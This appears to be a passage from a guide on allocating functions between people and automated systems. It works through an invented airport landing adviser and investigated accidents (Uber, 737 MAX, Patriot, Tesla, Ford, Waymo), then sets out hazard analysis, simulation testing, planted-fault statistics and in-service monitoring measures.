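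Rotation has the weakest support here. Monitoring got worse after about 20 minutes in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, which suggests changing the person on watch about that often, but the experiment didn't test such a change. A newcomer also arrives without a picture of the traffic. If each change needs a four-minute overlap, changing every 20 minutes adds 20% to staffing (illustrative) and creates three risky moments an hour. Rotating the task avoids this because the same controller alternates between watching the adviser and building the sequence herself, and keeps her picture of the traffic throughout.

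### A specification for the landing controller

The numbers below are illustrative starting points that the team would adjust in simulation.

| What the controller needs | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A view of the traffic | Radar stays visible at all times. Predicted arrival times appear before the proposed order. |
| A readable proposal | The display highlights what would change, names the aircraft whose order is uncertain and gives one reason. She can understand it within 25 seconds in nine cases out of ten. |
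| Knowledge of what is missing | The display shows whether anyone has entered the pilot's fuel state and other radio reports. |
| Steady advice | A proposal stays unchanged for 60 seconds unless it becomes unsafe. A new one replaces it only if it saves at least a minute of total delay. |
| Few interruptions | Changes that need her judgement average no more than nine an hour. |
| A warning she doesn't have to look for | An independent check reports unsafe spacing within five seconds and shows when it has stopped working. |
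| A judgement of her own | In unusual traffic, if at least five minutes remain, she marks the first aircraft before the proposal appears. |
| A manageable load | No more than 19 arrivals an hour, unless the airport can quickly hold traffic or add a colleague. |
| Practice | She sequences by hand for 30 minutes of every shift in moderate traffic. Once a month she handles heavy simulated traffic in which the adviser fails without notice. |

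Reading nine changes at 40 seconds each takes six minutes, or a tenth of the hour. If the adviser produces more than nine, engineers should raise the minimum saving required for a new proposal before they ask her to read faster.

Managers will be tempted to cut the practice first, because it causes delays every day and they see its benefit only when the adviser fails. The monthly simulator scores give them a reason to keep it, or to increase it if the scores begin to fall.

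## Recognise failures caused by neglect of human factors

In other fields, automation has already failed while people were supposed to be the safeguard, and official investigators have recorded what those people were expected to do and what they were able to do. It helps to put the same four questions to every case:

- Which function did the machine hold?
- What did the designers assume a person would do, and in how long?
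- What feedback was missing?
- What warning signs came first?

Distinguishing technical failure from neglect of human factors helps in choosing a remedy. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't do its job. Neglect of human factors means relying on a person to catch the machine's errors without providing what that task requires. Many accidents involve both, so an analyst can imagine repairing one at a time. If a better machine would have prevented the accident with the same person overseeing it, the technical failure was a cause. If better conditions for the person would have prevented it with the same faulty machine, neglect was also a cause.

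### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent U.S. agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls and take over in an emergency.

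| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
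| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages, with the car at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

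Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

Removing the delay alone would have done little. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking but had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

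The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

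The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road earlier that evening.

She could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded one because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But an alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would have been too late for a three-second response, so the software would also have had to recognise the danger sooner for a warning to be useful.

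Uber had reason to expect that operators would not always pay attention. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, and between April 2017 and February 2018 reviews of the footage caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. The company dismissed nine and retrained nine, but it still rarely checked the videos unless someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to note unusual events as well as watch the road.

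The investigation found that the operator's failure to monitor was the probable cause. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Either better software or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the Uber crash. In Uber's own simulation, its later software started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact, whatever the operator was doing. An attentive operator could have stopped the car even with the older software. The failure to predict the pedestrian's path was technical, but Uber also neglected human factors by leaving one operator, almost unsupervised, to watch a mostly reliable machine.

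### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes involved conventional software, with no trained model. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A system called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly.

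Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within a few seconds, counter it with switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut power to the motor that moved the tail. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots did not face the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

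Pilots also lacked important feedback. The flight manual didn't describe MCAS before the first crash, and an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but it kept starting again.

There were two warnings before the Lion Air crash. The U.S. House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. The day before the crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the crew eventually cut power to the motor and reached their destination. Their maintenance report left out important details, including that they had cut the power.

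After the first crash, regulators reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, as the procedure required, but then couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The bad readings and the dependence on one sensor were technical faults, and Boeing's later redesign addressed them by comparing both sensors and limiting what MCAS could do. But engineers had rated a false activation as less dangerous because they assumed pilots could quickly correct it, and this helped the weak design pass its safety assessment. This neglect of human factors also left the crews poorly prepared for the design's failure.

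### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a U.S. air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and guides interceptors to them. In an account published by CNAS (2017), a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s says that the human side of automation is often the hardest to get right. He describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew authorises each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the software can fire unless the crew stops it.

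During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy fighter, killing three people. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets.

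The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft did not send a recognisable reply to the battery's electronic identification request. As MIT Technology Review explains, the control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons. An icon is quick to read, but it doesn't give the crew an independent way to check the classification.

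The possible consequences also encouraged crews to fire. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) contrast the thousands of deaths a missed missile might cause with the fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Suppose a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot two. Firing then minimises expected deaths if the chance p that the target is a missile satisfies

1,000p > 2(1 − p),

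so p only has to exceed about 0.2%. An anti-radar missile threatens mainly the battery itself. With ten lives at stake instead of 1,000, the threshold is about 17%. A crew that trusts the icon will be far above either figure, so almost everything depends on the classification.

The British Board of Inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had understood the wider operational picture. It listed the battery's autonomous operation as a contributing factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its usual connection to higher command, which is different from firing in automatic mode. Either can happen without the other, and they need separate remedies, because more human control over firing won't give the crew information they lack.

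A U.S. Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised crews to operate Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, later found Patriot too autonomous and wanted troops to play a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

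The Army briefing reported that earlier exercises and tests in the region had already shown that Patriot identified too few aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying it "remains puzzled" that a robust fix for this deficiency had never attracted enough support.

The misclassification and failed identification were technical failures. The neglect of human factors was in giving the crew a minute to check a classification known to be unreliable, without the wider air picture. Better identification would probably have prevented the Tornado's loss. The case that better crew conditions would have prevented it is slightly weaker, because nobody can know how the crew would have used the extra information.

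### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the U.S. road safety regulator, began investigating crashes involving Autopilot. When it upgraded the investigation in 2022, it planned to examine whether Autopilot made drivers supervise less effectively.

The regulator reviewed 956 crashes and, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, set aside more than half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, another party was at fault or the crash wasn't relevant. Quartz reports that 467 remained. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.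 In the other 145, the car left the road in low-grip conditions such as rain.

In its closing summary, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The regulator also described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

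The drivers in the 211 frontal crashes therefore had time to react but weren't paying attention, and the car did too little to check whether they were watching the road. An alarm for drivers who look away wouldn't necessarily help with the unintended disengagements, because a driver may be paying attention and still believe that the car is steering.

The NTSB had already cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in its investigations of two Tesla crashes, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the other in Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to detect more reliably whether drivers were engaged.

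In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to add controls and alerts through a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another to find out whether the recall had worked, since vehicles with the update had also crashed. One part of the remedy let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a lever, to reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA pointed out in a letter that single-pull activation was not the default setting on cars already sold, and that drivers could change the setting while driving.

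In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software, which also requires a driver to supervise it.

Technical limits contributed to the crashes, since a car that recognised every obstacle would have avoided many of the frontal ones. But Tesla told drivers to expect such limits and to supervise the car, and the investigation faults the company mainly for failing to make sure that they did.

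### Ford BlueCruise: an investigation from 2026

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, while a camera checks whether they are looking ahead. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night and killed three people. The recorders showed no braking or steering by the driver or the car just before either impact.

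In San Antonio, Texas, a driver repeatedly looked at the car's central screen while travelling at about 75 mph. The monitoring system measured how long the driver looked away without a break, so a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If an alert sounded after five seconds, for example, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and then glanced at the road for half a second would spend 89% of the time looking away without hearing it. At 75 mph, the car covers about 134 metres during each four-second look. Adding up the time spent looking away over the past half-minute would catch this pattern.

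In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and probably using a phone, and the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needed about 2.6 times as much distance to brake from 72 mph as from 45 mph. BlueCruise did not require the car's speed-limiting assistance to be on.

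The driver's legal position differs sharply from Ford's. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and that Ford says it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The investigation found that this monitoring would have let her use a phone in a distracting way without alerting her.

Both crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle. This was a technical limit, and a recent federal standard now covers such situations. The weak attention monitoring, however, was neglect of human factors. Warnings can get a distracted driver to look back at the road, but better monitoring might not have been enough in Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired.

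### When the person gives the wrong answer

In all these cases a person failed to stop a machine's error, or had no good chance to. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a person instead gave a machine wrong information. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

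The findings are preliminary, and the investigators haven't yet determined the cause. They would need to know what the assistant could see, how long the assistant had to answer, and how often such questions have obvious answers. Waymo's cars ask similar questions at dark traffic lights, which caused the backlog during the San Francisco power cut. In Austin, the assistant did answer, but the answer was a wrong "No", which led a safely stopped car to commit a violation. A car that remained stopped until the assistant's answer matched its own sensor readings would be safer near a school bus, though it would block traffic more often.

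Similar incidents had happened before. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four after a software update in November 2025. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused. Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, and human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Testing Waymo's claim also requires knowing how often its cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus.

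Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The violations in which no person gave a wrong answer look more like technical failures, but the January incident also raises questions about the assistant's job.

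### The cases side by side

| Case | Machine's function | What the person had to do, and in how long | Missing feedback | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | All driving on mapped routes | Notice a danger and take over; two to four seconds if attentive | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact; few checks on operators | 18 operators caught breaking the phone rule |
| 737 MAX | Pushing the nose down in response to one sensor | Recognise and correct a false activation within a few seconds | No working sensor-disagreement alert on most aircraft; no description of MCAS in the manual | A slow response in a simulator; the same fault a day earlier |
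| Patriot | Classifying targets and, in automatic mode, firing | Check the Tornado's classification in about a minute | Reliable identification and the wider air picture | Poor identification in exercises |
| Tesla | Steering and speed | Supervise constantly; enough time to respond in 211 frontal crashes | Effective checks on attention; a clear sign of which functions were on | Crash investigations from 2016 onwards |
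| Ford | Steering and speed, hands-free | Supervise constantly and brake or steer around stopped vehicles; no exact time established | Alerts for repeated glances away or a phone in the line of sight | Weak driver monitoring in earlier crashes |
| Waymo | All driving, with questions to remote staff | Say whether the bus's signals were active; time not yet known | Not yet established | At least two dozen violations |

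In every row, a person serves as a safeguard, but these people lacked different things. The MAX pilots and the Patriot crew were paying attention but lacked time, information or suitable practice, so telling them to be more vigilant would have achieved little. The Uber operator and many of the Tesla drivers had enough time but weren't looking, as expected from laboratory research on how people monitor reliable machines. More information alone would not have helped them.

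The same safeguard appears in newer systems, such as the AI tools English hospitals are introducing to listen to consultations and write the notes. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) mentions products that suggest medical codes for a clinician to review. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation by England's health safety investigators, with findings due in summer 2027. The four questions apply here too, starting with how much time a doctor has between patients to compare the notes with what was said.

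Silent changes of mode are less common in these cases, but even an attentive person can miss them. Uber's software left the operator solely responsible for responding to the emergency for one second without alerting her. MCAS began moving the tail without displaying a message that it was active, and some Tesla drivers switched off the automated steering by accident. The investigations do not establish that such a change occurred in the Ford crashes or the loss of the Tornado.

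Responsibility without authority takes several forms. The MAX pilots were responsible for the flight while software repeatedly undid their corrections. The Patriot crew could formally decide whether to fire but couldn't get the information they needed to make that decision meaningful. The Uber operator had authority over the car, since she could have braked at any time, but not over the missing alert or the removal of her colleague. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

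A design team can look for these patterns before an accident. At the invented airport, the landing controller needs enough time, a clear handover, and the authority to slow arrivals or switch the adviser off. Without that authority, she will be held responsible for a workload that her managers set.

### The hindsight objection

A design flaw looks more obvious once people know the outcome. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. They varied whether the harm was temporary or permanent and kept everything else the same. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. Accident investigators nearly always know that the outcome was severe, so the same bias may affect their judgments.

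Hindsight bias weakens claims about what designers should have foreseen more than claims about how an accident happened. The Tempe car's stopping distance is the same whether or not the analyst knows that someone died, but hindsight is much more likely to distort the judgement that Uber should have expected its operator to watch television.

Evidence recorded before an accident offers some protection against hindsight bias. Before the accidents discussed here, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, Boeing had seen a pilot respond too slowly, and Army exercises had shown that the Patriot missile system identified aircraft poorly.

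But investigators look for such warnings where something has already gone wrong. If companies without accidents have ignored just as many, the warnings can't explain why one company had an accident and another didn't. Comparing similar companies helps. For the Tesla investigation, NHTSA also asked other manufacturers how they kept drivers engaged, and concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for engaging drivers with unusually permissive automation. The other investigations provide less evidence of this kind.

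Allowing for hindsight, neglect of human factors was probably one of the conditions that made these accidents possible, but the investigations don't show that anyone could have predicted which system would fail or when.

### The accidents people prevented

The other objection is that investigators study failures, while successful rescues usually leave no report. Suppose one system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and people catch 990, while another makes 50 and people catch 40. People catch 99% of the first system's errors and only 80% of the second's, but each system has ten accidents, so a collection of accident reports would look the same for both.

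The records include a few rescues. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash landed safely despite the same fault. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the stationary car. In Philadelphia, another driver avoided the stopped vehicles but then lost control and hit the barriers. So people could sometimes avoid the obstacle, though the cars in front may have hidden it from the Ford drivers until the last moment.

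When an operator took over from the software in an Uber car, the car's tablet offered one button to report a potentially hazardous situation and another to report odd but harmless behaviour by the software. Uber could have used the number of hazard reports and the miles driven to estimate how often operators were preventing crashes. The reports would have missed dangers that nobody noticed, and operators might have pressed the wrong button or none at all.

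These cases can't show that people are generally poor safeguards, or what share of all accidents neglect causes. They do support the claim that particular arrangements made a rescue less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that two-person crews catch 99% of a car's dangerous errors and single operators catch 95%. Removing the second person would then multiply the missed errors by five, from 1% to 5%, even though the remaining operator would still catch nearly all the errors. The Tempe report doesn't contain the counts needed to calculate the real difference.

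Records of accidents are incomplete too. NHTSA couldn't use many of the Tesla crashes because the data were insufficient. In the Ford investigation, NTSB found that the company's data-collection programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported. A system may therefore appear more dangerous because its manufacturer records more of its crashes.

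## Test the allocation and keep checking it in use

Accident reports come too late to help the people involved, and they leave out flawed systems that have not yet had an accident. A design team can check its allocation before anyone depends on it. The easiest checks need only a drawing, so they should come first, followed by simulation, trials with real operators and measurements in service.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, point out that testers have focused on the performance and reliability of the technical product rather than on how it fits with its operators. A landing adviser with nearly perfect arrival times could pass every such test even if the controller never has time to read its proposals.

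### On paper: look for unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a design. Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail. STPA also finds accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact dangerously. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
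3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Trace how those circumstances could arise, and turn the causes into requirements.

At the invented airport, one loss is a crash after an aircraft runs out of fuel. The matching hazard is an aircraft that stays in the queue longer than its fuel safely allows. The drawing has the airport's managers and the adviser's engineers at the top, then the adviser and the controller, then the pilots and their aircraft. One of its control actions is the adviser's proposal of a landing order, which could be unsafe in four ways:

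| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | A pilot declares an emergency and the adviser proposes no new order |
| The action itself is dangerous | The adviser puts an aircraft that is short of fuel in fifth place |
| The timing is wrong | The proposal appears after the newcomer had to turn |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The old order stays on the screen after the runway has changed |

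The team writes out the second row in full. The adviser proposes fifth place for an aircraft whose pilot has reported low fuel, which keeps the aircraft in the queue too long. The team then traces the causes. The adviser relied on the flight plan, which showed enough fuel. The pilot's report went only to the controller, by radio, and she was giving instructions to two other aircraft and didn't type it in. She then accepted the proposal because the aircraft looked like all the others on her screen and she assumed the adviser had allowed for its fuel.

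The radio, the model and the display all worked as designed, so a search for faulty parts would find nothing. The controller's specification already calls for a display that shows whether anyone has entered the fuel state, and the analysis shows why that requirement matters and how to test it. The team simulates a pilot reporting low fuel at the busiest minute of the hour and checks whether the aircraft moves up the order in time.

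The failure modes listed by Larwood and colleagues start from a message between person and machine. STPA starts from a loss, so it also covers people who never use the display, such as a manager who raises the number of arrivals.

The work takes time, though less than most trials. In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) needed 54 hours to model one case, an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside a crewed one. They used a version of STPA that covers coordination between several decision-makers, and they distinguish coordination from communication. For example, two controllers can pass on every message and still give priority to different aircraft.

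### How PHASE adapts STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems and wrote up their changes to the method as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). A Dutch system uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. A Canadian one uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to set insulin doses without a person in the loop. In the third case, artists use image generators to draw storyboards.

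The guideline changes each step somewhat. Losses include lost privacy or creativity as well as injury and damage. The analysts draw boundaries around building and using a model rather than around the model itself, because developers can choose the data but have little control over what the model learns from it. In the third step, an action often becomes unsafe because of its social setting rather than its timing. The last step adds a cause that matters less for conventional machines: retraining or wider use can change what the system does faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

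The change to the drawing is the most useful one for function allocation. In ordinary STPA, each part is usually fixed as either a controller or something controlled. Rismani and colleagues found that the sepsis warning could be either. If doctors may ignore it, it gives them information. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctors, although it is still officially called "decision support". The landing adviser would move up the drawing in the same way if managers made controllers justify every rejected proposal in writing, and this would change the allocation without any change to the software.

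Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of hazards across the case studies. Model developers often use data that another group collected and processed, with no feedback between the two groups. In the storyboard case, the data scientist and the analyst responsible for safety requirements had no feedback loop, which suggested that nobody was controlling the quality of the training data. Rismani and colleagues propose an approval step for the data as a possible remedy. At the airport, the equivalent gap would be between the controllers who reject proposals and the engineers who retrain the adviser. If the engineers receive a rejection without its reason, they can't tell whether the controller was responding to a low-fuel report or following a personal preference.

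Testing the model alone doesn't reveal such a gap. An audit could find the sepsis model accurate and fair, and a baby could still be harmed because a doctor trusted an imperfect warning too much. The case studies show that analysts can apply the method, but they don't show that it prevents harm. One researcher did the analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, and suggest that several people analyze the system separately and compare their lists of hazards. Framing everything as control and feedback also fits some human relationships badly, such as the one between two colleagues making a decision together.

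### In simulation: let the system live with its own actions

The easiest way to test a trained model is to replay recorded data and compare its answers with what happened. Engineers call this open-loop testing, because the model's answers don't affect its next input. In closed-loop testing, the simulated world responds to each action, so a mistake changes the situation for the system's next decision.

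Replaying a recorded drive can hide errors that build up on the road. Suppose, for illustration, that a self-driving car drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second. The replay puts it back on the human driver's recorded path at every step, so the error never exceeds 10 centimetres and looks harmless. On the road, with 85 centimetres to spare on each side, the same car would leave its lane in less than nine seconds.

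In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues measured the gap using nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. The open-loop score reflects how closely a planner's intended path matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives in simulation and loses points for collisions, leaving the road and poor progress, among other things. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

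| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network that predicts the human driver's path | 86 | 54 |
| Rules that simulate several possible paths and choose the best | 42 | 92 |
| Older rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |

A team that relied on replay would have chosen the worst driver of the three. The network was good at continuing the motion of a car that a person had been driving, but when it drove by itself, it had to continue from its own recent motion, including its errors. The rule-based planner often drove differently from the human, so it lost points in replay even when its driving was safe.

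The landing adviser has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. Suppose it leaves three seconds more than necessary behind every aircraft. In replay, each gap is three seconds off, which hardly matters. In a continuous queue, the delays add up, so the aircraft 20 places back lands a minute late. Replay also can't show how the controller would have responded to a proposal, because the controller in the recording never saw one.

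But closed-loop results depend on the simulator. Dauner and colleagues also scored the human driver's recorded path, which got 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 80 when simulated cars reacted to it. The driving was identical both times, so the difference came from the simulated traffic. The airport's team should first check that its simulator can reproduce a few real days of arrivals, including how long pilots take to slow down.

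Replay is still worth doing because it needs few resources and uses real traffic. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a live version used by Tesla, called "shadow mode", in which a new model runs in customers' cars without controlling them while more than 200 triggers flag errors worth collecting. The adviser could run this way for a few months, predicting arrival times that no controller sees. This would catch bad predictions in local weather, but like replay it is an open-loop test, because nobody acts on the output.

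According to Ullrich and colleagues, Waymo treats its performance measures as predictions until its cars are in service, then compares them with real driving. The airport team could likewise write down before launch how much it expects the adviser to reduce delays and how many errors it expects controllers to catch, so that it can't adjust those expectations later to fit the results.

### With real operators

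A simulated controller gets tired, distracted or annoyed with the software only if someone programs that behaviour in, so the next check needs the people who will do the job. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled systems in realistic operation. Three of its requirements are particularly relevant to the human role. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and assess the instructions and resources that users receive.

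Testers could check the first requirement by stopping the simulation just before the adviser updates its proposal and asking the controller to predict the new one. A controller who is usually right in normal wind but wrong in a gale doesn't know the adviser's limits, even if she likes using it.

The manual contains no pass marks. Under human-machine integration, it describes workload as how much work the system can handle rather than how hard the operator has to work, although elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testing procedures for them mature, so a language model that reads weather notices for the adviser would be outside its scope. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that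 engineers run while they are still building a system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is preparing a standard for testing people and AI together. Its *Proposed Standard* is still an outline, with planned sections on types of human-AI error and on testing over a system's whole life.

A trial of the landing adviser should include at least the following conditions, which a demonstration would probably leave out:

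- **Workload:** the busiest hour the airport expects, with radio calls that interrupt the controller while she is reading.
- **Faults:** wrong proposals together with everything else that would go wrong at the same time. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the accompanying alarms.
- **Handovers:** some that she expects and some that she doesn't, in both directions, and at least one in which her acceptance gets lost.
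- **Missing information:** facts that reach her only by voice.

The manual also requires test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The same rule makes sense for scenarios and people. Controllers who helped design the display will know what it means when it flickers, but their colleagues won't, and a trial that includes only the controllers who helped would miss this problem.

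### How many planted faults are enough?

To find out how often a controller misses a wrong proposal, the team has to know which proposals are wrong. It can arrange this by planting faults. Suppose it plants 60 in the simulator and the controllers catch every one. If they really missed a share p of such faults, the probability of no misses would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives approximately the same upper limit.

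Tighter claims need many more faults. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 299 faults without a miss. A single miss in 60 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. A team that wants to allow for one miss and still claim 5% needs 93 faults. The team should choose the number of faults in advance, because if it keeps adding faults until the result looks good, it will eventually get a good result by luck.

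The faults also have to be rare, or the controllers will start to look for them. With one fault in each 90-minute session, 60 faults take 90 hours of simulator time, which ten controllers could share at nine hours each.

The result applies only to those ten controllers and to faults like the planted ones. If one controller in ten is a careless checker, a random group of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none. Testing 60 versions of "spacing too small" also doesn't show whether controllers would catch a proposal that is wrong only because of something a pilot said. The calculation treats the 60 results as independent, although a controller who misses one fault may well miss the next for the same reason. It would be more honest to report the catch rate for each controller and each type of fault, even if the numbers are small.

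### What to measure in use

After launch, the system's own records can supply most of the measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Proposals the controller changes or rejects, divided by proposals shown | A sudden change in either direction |
| Overrides that were right | Overrides better than the original proposal, divided by overrides reviewed | Many overrides that made things worse |
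| Time to respond | Time from display to choice, including the slowest tenth | Answers too quick for anyone to have read the proposal |
| Requests left unanswered | Offers that ended in the fallback, divided by offers made | A rise in busy hours |
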